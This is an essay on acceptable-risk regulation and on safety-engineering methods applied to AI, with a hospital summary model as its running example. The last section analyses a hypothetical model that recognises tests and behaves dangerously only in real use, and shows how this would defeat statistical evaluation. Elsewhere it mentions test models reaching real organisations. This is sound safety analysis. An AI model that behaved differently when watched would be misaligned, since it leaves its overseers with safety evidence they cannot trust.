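The upper limits rarely affect decisions because most risks are already well below them. Even among British construction workers, only about 1 in 21,000 died at work in 1999–2000. Most decisions therefore fall in the middle row, where a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. As an invented example, suppose a machine guard would prevent half a death on average over its lifetime, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The guard's benefit is then worth £1 million. If the guard cost £1.5 million, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but HSE's rule would probably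 still require it. At £100 million, the company could refuse. The rule sets no exact ratio, so inspectors and courts have to judge the cases in between.

HSE combines several tests because each has a weakness when used alone. A fixed limit can make regulators plan for worst cases that hardly resemble reality. Comparing costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so it could let a few people bear a very high risk as long as many others gained. A rule that everyone must use the best available technology would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories.

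The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines acceptable risk relative to other dangers. Under the goals it set in 1986, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying from cancer. A second goal applies the same percentage to their risk of sudden death in an accident. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of dying in an accident, so this goal limits the added risk to about 1 in 2 million per year. Many in the industry had wanted a limit of 1%. The goals count only deaths from radiation, so they would leave out deaths caused by an evacuation like Fukushima's.

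The NRC also requires plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that a draft rule would remove this requirement. According to the law firm Pillsbury, inspectors would then check whether plants stay within fixed limits, not whether their goals for reducing doses are strict enough. This would be simpler, but a plant just under the limit would have less reason to reduce doses further, even when the improvement is cheap.

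### Comparison with people, and benefit against risk

Whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver depends on which driver it is compared with. A German government ethics commission proposed in 2017 that automated driving should do less harm overall than human driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "careful and competent" human driver as its standard. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver, a fleet with 30% fewer crashes than average passes the German test and fails the British one. The British test is also harder to apply because data on careful drivers is lacking.

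The test is easier to pass where existing practice is poor. An eye-screening system slightly less accurate than a specialist might worsen care in a city full of specialists but improve it in a Thai clinic where patients wait two weeks for a result.

EU law requires that a medical device's risks be acceptable when weighed against its benefits to the patient, and that manufacturers reduce those risks as far as possible without worsening that balance. A heart valve that carries a 2% risk of death may be acceptable for someone who would soon die without it, but the same risk would be unacceptable for a contact lens. Weighing benefit against risk works fairly well in medicine because the same patient usually gets both. A robotaxi, by contrast, benefits its passenger but also puts pedestrians at risk.

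### One fleet under two tests

Imagine a city of a million people where human drivers kill 50 people a year. One of the 50 is among the 20,000 children who take the school bus. A driverless fleet that replaced all the human drivers would cause far fewer deaths overall, but its cars sometimes drive past stopped school buses. The numbers are invented:

| | Deaths per year, human drivers | Deaths per year, fleet | Risk per person, human drivers | Risk per person, fleet |
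|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 bus children | 1 | 4 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 980,000 other residents | 49 | 16 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 61,000 |
| Whole city | 50 | 20 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

If the city compares the fleet with human drivers, it should accept the fleet, which would prevent 30 deaths a year. If it applies HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, it should refuse, because the bus children's risk is twice the limit. Human drivers stay within the limit although they kill more than twice as many people. (HSE wrote its limit for industrial hazards, not road traffic.)

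The city could give children's deaths more weight, but this would change the result of the comparison only if a child's death counted more than 11 times as much as another resident's, because the fleet saves 33 other residents and results in three children's deaths. HSE notes that nobody has agreed on such a weight, although it applies stricter criteria when someone wants to build a school near a hazardous plant.

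Keeping the fleet off the roads in school hours would satisfy both tests. Suppose human drivers then did 30% of the driving, and the children's extra risk disappeared. About 27 people would die each year, including one child at a school bus. That is far fewer than 50, but seven more than with the unrestricted fleet. Making the cars wait beside every possible school bus would probably protect the children at a much lower cost. Under the rule of reasonable cost, the operator would have to do this even if the fleet had passed the other two tests.

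### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act leaves much of this decision to the provider, the company that supplies the system. In the European Commission's current text, Article 9 requires that the residual risk of a high-risk system "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges it or how much risk is acceptable. In practice the provider judges first, and for most stand-alone systems no outside body has to check that judgement before release.

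*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission draft's approach to acceptable risk unworkable. It recommended considering reasonableness, costs and benefits, with more guidance from regulators and more involvement of the people concerned. The final Act partly matches these recommendations. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. But the provider must reduce those risks by design "as far as technically feasible", which, unlike HSE's rule, does not mention cost.

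Some operational risks therefore fall outside the article. If a hospital cuts its night shift from four nurses to three, its dose calculator becomes more dangerous, but the provider can do little about that. Providers must at least consider users' likely training and work setting. They must also test the system against probability thresholds they chose beforehand, and consider whether it could harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

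Much of the remaining risk is left to human supervisors. Under *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, oversight should address in particular the risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it in a safe state. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much, though the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggested that such awareness is weak protection. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and border control.

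After releasing a system, providers must monitor its performance and use the results to update their risk assessment. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. The EU's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. It also confirms that most of these rules do not apply directly to products such as cars and aircraft. The laws covering those products will eventually include similar requirements.

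None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties were due to start, according to the National Law Review. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices.

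### Refusing a technology or releasing it sooner

Perrow wanted society to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict some other technologies, such as genetic engineering, and tolerate and improve the rest, including aviation. He sorted technologies by how bad their worst accident could be and how costly it would be to do without them. Regulators occasionally make similar decisions. Britain banned the manufacture of 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that causes cancer, because nobody could find controls that the authorities trusted. HSE also accepts that the public may reject a risk that experts consider well controlled.

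But abandoning a technology can kill people too. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's withdrawal from nuclear power caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from the coal plants that replaced some of the electricity. Perrow could reply that Germany might have closed its coal plants first, and that one nuclear catastrophe could outweigh decades of such deaths. His case depends on how likely that catastrophe is, and three serious accidents are too few to show this.

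Delay does similar harm. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that America could save hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades by allowing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect. The argument is strong if the cars are 10% safer, but Kalra's earlier work on test mileage showed that this is very hard to know before release. A regulator who relies on a developer's optimistic estimate could approve cars that are more dangerous than the drivers they replace. Gradual release reduces both problems, because some people benefit early and a mistake affects fewer people.

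### The people who bear the risk

People accept much higher risks when they choose them. According to MIRI's essay by a former refinery risk assessor, NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, while a well-run refinery rarely accepts more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a death from any one source. The astronauts know the danger and want to go, but the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late during the San Francisco blackout had not agreed to the risk.

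The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, notes that people who create a risk may think their precautions adequate while those who bear it disagree, particularly if they gain nothing from it. It also warns that very risk-averse people may demand precautions far out of proportion to the danger. Consulting the public therefore doesn't guarantee a sensible standard, but excluding the public leaves the decision to those who profit from the risk.

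Britain's limits came partly from this objection. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, Sir Frank Layfield wrote in 1986 that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". He asked for published guidelines that the public, experts and Parliament could debate, and HSE produced them. The public has sometimes wanted stricter controls than the risk figures alone would justify. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run such activities, although the historical risk of death was low. People evidently expected extra care from a company in charge of teenagers.

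### What AI laboratories have published

Nobody can debate a company's risk estimate until the company publishes it. In December 2025, the MIRI essay complained that no major AI laboratory seemed to have published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work. The essay takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses a median estimate of 5–10% from a 2023 survey of AI experts. Its author guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Even with the most favourable of these figures, the risk would be about 1 in 20,000. That is about 17 times the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project, when he decided to leave if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million.

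These numbers are very rough. The survey figure covers the whole field over an unspecified period, so it is not comparable with a refinery's yearly risk. Many researchers also reject it, but a laboratory that considers it far too high could publish its own estimate.

In its February 2026 sabotage risk report for its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assessed the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. This partly answers the complaint, because it states the residual risk for one model and one kind of hazard. But it gives no probability over a set period, so nobody can compare it with the limits that HSE or the NRC use.

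Giving a wide range for the probability of failure, along with its assumptions, would let outsiders see which assumption matters most and argue about it. A laboratory could object that it has no failure records from which to calculate a probability, and that a precise figure would mislead people, as the first large reactor study did by understating its uncertainty. A wide range would be useful even then.

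The estimate would also have to cover how people use the model. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin found in *The Missing Variable* (2025) that standard risk equations have no separate term for how well an AI system, its operators and their organisation work together.

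## Which of these methods work for AI systems?

Hazard analysis, conventional safeguards and incident reporting can all work for AI, because none of them requires understanding what happens inside a model. A stated operating domain and a safety case are practical for a system with one narrow task, but much harder to produce for a general-purpose model. Probability estimates are the least useful so far, since nobody has a reliable failure rate to base them on.

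A hospital might use a language model, a program that has learned from a very large number of examples how to produce text, to summarise each patient's notes for the doctors on the next shift. The main hazard is that a doctor relies on a summary that omits something important, such as a penicillin allergy.

| Method | What it needs | What the hospital can get |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A list of harms and a picture of who controls what | Enough, because the use is specific |
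| Stated operating domain | Limits that someone can enforce | Some limits, if the hospital's software restricts the model |
| Independent layers | Safeguards that do not fail together with the model | Conventional checks, but not copies of the model |
| Probability estimates | A stable failure rate | A rough rate for common errors, until the next update |
| Safety case | Evidence for every step of an argument | Good evidence about the checks, weak evidence about the model |
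| Incident reporting | People who notice errors and can safely report them | Detailed logs, but many errors that nobody notices |

### Hazard analysis

Analysts can start from the harm, so they do not need a complete specification, which nobody writes for a learned model. The developers choose examples and a target for the model to predict, and the target can differ from what they want. Kroll and colleagues describe an American model that helped decide which patients should get extra care. It used the cost of a patient's healthcare to measure how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of target would cause it.

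Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied STPA, which examines every control action in a system, to two machine learning systems, one that monitors drug prescriptions and one used for face recognition in criminal justice. In both, they found previously unrecognised hazards involving the people and institutions around the model. According to Kroll and colleagues, Jatho's group also found in a 2023 study that a sociologist was particularly valuable as a critic of safety claims. These results are encouraging, but finding new hazards in two systems does not show that STPA finds most hazards, or that anyone was safer afterwards.

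Acting on the findings seems to be harder. Kroll and colleagues cite research by Rismani and colleagues (2023) in which practitioners struggled to connect controls on one component with hazards of the whole system. For instance, the hospital's developers could train the model to mention allergies more often, but the hazard also depends on whether a tired doctor opens the full record, which the developers do not control.

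Some older methods need new questions. Engineers using a method called HAZOP go through a system's outputs and ask what would happen if each one were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI they may also have to ask what would happen if an output were biased, offensive or a lie. The extra question matters for the summaries because a careful doctor may look up a patient's allergies if a summary omits them, but a fluent, false statement that the patient has none removes the reason to look.

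Other methods fit AI systems badly. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Khlaaf objects that engineers developed it for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measured rates. A model's errors come from its design and training, so a list of part failures would miss most of them.

The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Dobbe discusses a Dutch scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell deep into debt, and some had to sell their homes. Dobbe argues that the analysis should have included what a false accusation does to a family. The designers could then have required, for example, that nobody lose money before having a chance to contest the decision.

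### An operating domain for a general-purpose model

Khlaaf proposes assessing a general-purpose model one use at a time, and describes each use with an operational design domain, a concept borrowed from self-driving cars. Her scheme has five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system that could lead to harm, legally protected characteristics, and the organisation's assets.

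One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies skin cancer. The hazard is that its training images do not represent some groups of patients. This becomes dangerous when someone uses the program on non-white skin, where it may mistake a cancer for something harmless. She rates the severity as "critical" and the frequency as "probable". The severity follows from the disease, but the frequency is a judgement, and she calls estimating such likelihoods an open problem.

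The scheme also takes a lot of work, because assessors are supposed to consider how the entries under the different headings interact. For a single application, the main entries alone (8 kinds of people, 6 parts of the system, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset) make 6,384 combinations. Most of these are easy to dismiss, but assessors still have to go through them for every application.

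A company can narrow the task by restricting the model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice service doesn't need its language model to explain how to make chemical weapons, and its software should make such requests impossible. Similarly, the hospital's software could send the model only the notes of adult inpatients, since the record contains each patient's age and ward. It would be much harder to stop a surgeon from using a summary to decide whether to operate.

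A written limit therefore protects people only if something detects when the system has left it, which was the problem with Waymo's cars and the Atlanta flood. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby discuss "micro-ODDs", small operating domains that each have their own safeguard. In slow traffic the safeguard might be radar with emergency braking, while on an open road it might be cameras that look further ahead and slow the car. The car would need a trustworthy way to tell which domain it is in, but this may be simpler than recognising everything on the road.

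A test environment is also an operating context and can create hazards. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that models under test had reached real organisations because the test environments were misconfigured.

### Independent layers

Like the nuclear regulators, Bloomfield and Rushby want simpler, conventional systems, which they call guards, to keep the AI within safe limits. For example, an AI might fly a drone while a conventional navigation system checks that the drone stays within a permitted block of airspace. If the drone leaves that airspace, a conventional guidance system takes over.

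A guard only works against dangers it can detect, however. Suppose the hospital's model omits the allergy from 1 in every 500 summaries of patients who have one. The hospital adds a short program that compares each summary with the allergy list in the patient's record and catches 99% of omissions, which would leave 1 in 50,000. But if staff recorded a fifth of all allergies only in their written notes, the program would miss those, and about 1 in 2,400 summaries would still lack the allergy. A program that could find allergies in written notes would itself need a language model.

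Self-driving cars have the same problem, because recognising a pedestrian generally takes machine learning. An emergency brake with simpler sensors can act as a guard, but only against some collisions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which the automatic brakes of ordinary cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Such a brake can also stop the car unnecessarily. If the main software correctly identifies an object as an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it, the brake may detect only an obstacle and stop the car violently.

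To reduce such stops, they propose an intermediate layer like the one many nuclear plants have between normal control and emergency shutdown. A second AI system could treat every object as an obstacle and change lanes early, so the brake rarely has to act. Nobody would need to prove that this second system is highly reliable, because the brake would still provide the final protection.

If the hospital used another copy of its model as the guard, the copy would probably overlook the same unusual phrase because it learned from the same examples, just as a shared defect stops identical pumps. A model from another company may also be less independent than it looks. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how Grok, a language model from xAI, refused a request "as it goes against OpenAI's use case policy". They presume that Grok had learned from web text written by the models of OpenAI, a competitor. They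 also see no feasible way to show that two AI systems fail independently, since some situations are hard for both.

Using copies of the same system also spreads its errors widely. Kroll and colleagues cite a faulty 2024 update to a popular security program, which stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport and finance. If 500 hospitals used the same summary model, a bad update could make it omit the same information in all of them at once.

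Oil and gas companies already use layers of protection called safety barriers. They often draw them as a bow tie, with an event such as a gas leak in the middle, the barriers that prevent it on the left and those that limit the damage on the right. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), who work for the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describe how AI could fit into this approach. An AI system could act as a barrier by shutting down equipment, monitor whether the other barriers still work, or help operators find the cause when many alarms go off at once.

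Monitoring can still create risk, even though it looks like the safest of these uses because the AI doesn't operate the equipment. A model that monitors forty valves could miss the same kind of fault in all of them, and staff who trust it may stop inspecting the valves themselves. Ringstad and colleagues point out that plants produce plenty of data on normal operation and very little on accidents, so a model may be least accurate in the conditions it is meant to detect. They conclude that existing methods can accommodate AI, but that companies still lack practical tools for doing so. They do not report a trial on a real installation.

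### Probability estimates when the model keeps changing

A failure rate is useful only while the system and its surroundings stay roughly the same. To show that the model omits an allergy in fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries, the hospital would have to check about 30,000 relevant summaries and find no omission. If its staff can check 5,000 a month, this takes six months. If the supplier updates the model every month, the staff have to start again before they can finish.

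The hospital could insist on keeping one version for a year, but it would also keep that version's known faults. Even an unchanged model can perform worse as doctors start to use new drugs and abbreviations.

Studying the design cannot make up for the missing tests, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, as Khlaaf explains. Developers of the most advanced models often rely on red teams, people who try to provoke harmful output. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this far too weak for risks that the developers describe as catastrophic. They cite an evaluation in which the best model, OpenAI's o1, failed 26% of the tests and the worst, DeepSeek's R1, failed all of them. Newer models have since replaced both, and testers who try to provoke failures will find more of them than ordinary users. Still, Bloomfield and Rushby associate even modest assurance with a failure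 rate of around one in a million, and a 1% rate would be 10,000 times that.

An analyst can sometimes do without the model's failure rate by assuming that the model always fails. Suppose every summary omitted the allergy, the hospital's program missed 1% of listed allergies, and a pharmacist's independent check of prescriptions missed 5%. About 1 in 2,000 patients with a listed allergy would then be unprotected. The hospital can measure both miss rates. It needs to know how often the model fails only if it finds this worst-case result unacceptable, because safety then depends on the model.

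Large internet companies have some experience with software that changes constantly. Kroll and colleagues describe site reliability engineering, in which managers agree in advance how much failure they will accept. For example, a service that must be available 99.9% of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up this "error budget", the company delays new features. Managers can usually override the rule, but they must then explain why in a formal review.

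The hospital could similarly agree with its supplier that if the checking program catches more than ten omitted allergies in a month, the supplier may release only corrections. Kroll and colleagues note that site reliability engineers deliberately accept "the right amount" of failure, which is reasonable for a website that is briefly down. This approach would not be appropriate for deaths, but it suits errors that another safeguard has caught.

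### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. The hospital's main claim might be that the summaries will almost never lead a doctor to give a patient a drug the patient is allergic to. It would divide this into smaller claims that each need their own evidence, for instance that the program finds listed allergies that are missing from a summary, that staff keep the list complete, and that the pharmacist checks prescriptions against the record rather than the summary.

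Bloomfield and Rushby say such arguments should have no gaps, and that no credible new information should be able to change the conclusion. Reviewers should search for "defeaters", facts that would undermine a claim. For example, an audit showing that a fifth of allergies are missing from the list would defeat the claim that the list is complete. The evidence must also support a useful claim. Records of the developers testing the model on 2,000 records show what work they did, but the hospital needs to know whether a certain kind of error is absent.

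Philip Koopman objects that a self-driving car operates in an open world that nobody can fully predict, so an argument about its safety will always have gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that developers can state in the argument what is poorly understood, treat it as a remaining doubt and plan to monitor it. This is a good answer for doubts that somebody has thought of, but Koopman's objection still applies to the rest.

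By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, a case that relies on the AI's own good behaviour is not feasible in most current applications, but one that relies on conventional guards can be, as with the drone. Even then, it may be expensive. Assurance for the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than developing the software, and few hospitals would pay that much for a summary tool. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many uses of AI need less assurance than an aircraft does, but they find it hard to say which parts of the full argument a developer could leave out.

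A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the rest of the group saw the criticism as a formality. They conclude that a critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. More documents do not necessarily help. Ringstad and colleagues worry that highly detailed schemes make risk very hard to control in practice. Their example is the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance includes a matrix with hundreds of entries.

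### Incident reporting

Incident reports are useful even if nobody can explain why a model made a mistake. One report can lead to a correction in every copy of the model, and a computer can record exactly which version produced each output. Aviation took decades to equip aircraft with comparable recorders.

Developers can also count minor events that come before serious ones. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car that should keep at least a metre away from pedestrians. If a fleet's cars start to pass closer than that more often, something is wrong, even if they have not hit anyone. The hospital could count how often its program has to add a missing allergy. A jump in this number after an update would be a warning well before a patient was hurt.

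Many of a language model's errors go unnoticed. If a patient's summary omits a penicillin allergy but the patient needs no penicillin that week, no harm results and nobody reports the error. To estimate how many errors it is missing, a hospital would have to compare a random sample of summaries with the full notes.

Investigators also need to know why people made their choices. Software tools automatically keep a history of every version, but according to Kroll and colleagues, teams record their decisions about goals and requirements haphazardly, if at all. An investigator may therefore find out which version omitted the allergy, but not who knew that this could happen.

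Once a hazard is known, somebody has to act on it. Kroll and colleagues describe a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank which showed that rising interest rates could badly damage the bank's bond holdings. The bank's risk department responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed after it had to sell bonds at a loss. Kroll and colleagues therefore want AI companies to have protected reporting like that in aviation and medicine, and real consequences for ignoring a known hazard.

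### Is AI too novel for known methods?

Kroll and colleagues criticise writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, both known for warning about superintelligent AI, for assuming that AI is so alien that safety has to start from scratch. In their view, safety is a property of the whole organisation and how it uses a model, whatever the technology, so a company that rushes its releases, discourages bad news and leaves users to catch the errors will have accidents with AI, as others did with reactors and aircraft. They also reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI because they think these distract from the harm existing systems cause.

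Researchers who worry about AI with goals of its own point out that the older methods mostly assume faults without intent. A worn pump fails at the same rate whether or not an inspector is watching, but a model might behave well when it detects a test and differently in use.

Suppose a model acts dangerously in 1 of every 1,000 real cases but never in a case that it recognises as a test. It is given 30,000 tests, recognises them all and passes. The usual calculation would put its failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, though the true rate is ten times that. Disguising the tests better would help a great deal. If the model recognised only 90% of them, the other 3,000 would produce three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 5%. But to interpret the results this way, the testers would have to know how often the disguise works.

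Engineers have dealt with concealment before. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and ran the full exhaust controls only then. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Unlike the people at Volkswagen who designed the deception and could explain it, the developers of an AI model might not know that it had learned to deceive.

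Some known methods also account for intent, though they come from security rather than safety. Khlaaf describes safety as protecting the world from the system, and security as usually protecting the system from outside adversaries. A model that hides its behaviour would be more like a dishonest employee. Banks deal with this danger by limiting what each person can do alone and requiring a second person to approve large payments. Limiting a model's access should work much the same way. A second approval from another copy of the model would be worth little, because that copy might share the first one's aims as well as its errors.

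Bloomfield and Rushby favour conventional engineering for today's AI, but they consider it infeasible to guard an artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals. A guard checks actions against a picture of the world in human terms, and such a system might understand the world in different terms. They think its developers would have to make sure that its goals agree with ours, a problem that aviation and nuclear power never had to solve.

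Each side concedes a good deal. Kroll and colleagues do not dismiss technical work on models, and they leave open whether Leveson's accident model applies to systems that learn their behaviour from examples. They also warn that people may mistake a detailed analysis for proof that a system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the form and timing of general intelligence are unknowable, so nobody can yet identify its hazards. They find existential risk poorly defined and ask for step-by-step scenarios of how it would arise, as in ordinary hazard analysis.

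Kroll and colleagues seem to be right about the hospital's summary model, since nearly everything that could go wrong with it has a parallel in older systems. Their position is weaker for a model that can act on its own over a computer network and may be able to tell when someone is testing it. Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 already treats a model's own misaligned actions as a hazard to assess. Setting that hazard aside as hypothetical would go against Kroll and colleagues' own advice to look for what could go wrong before it does.
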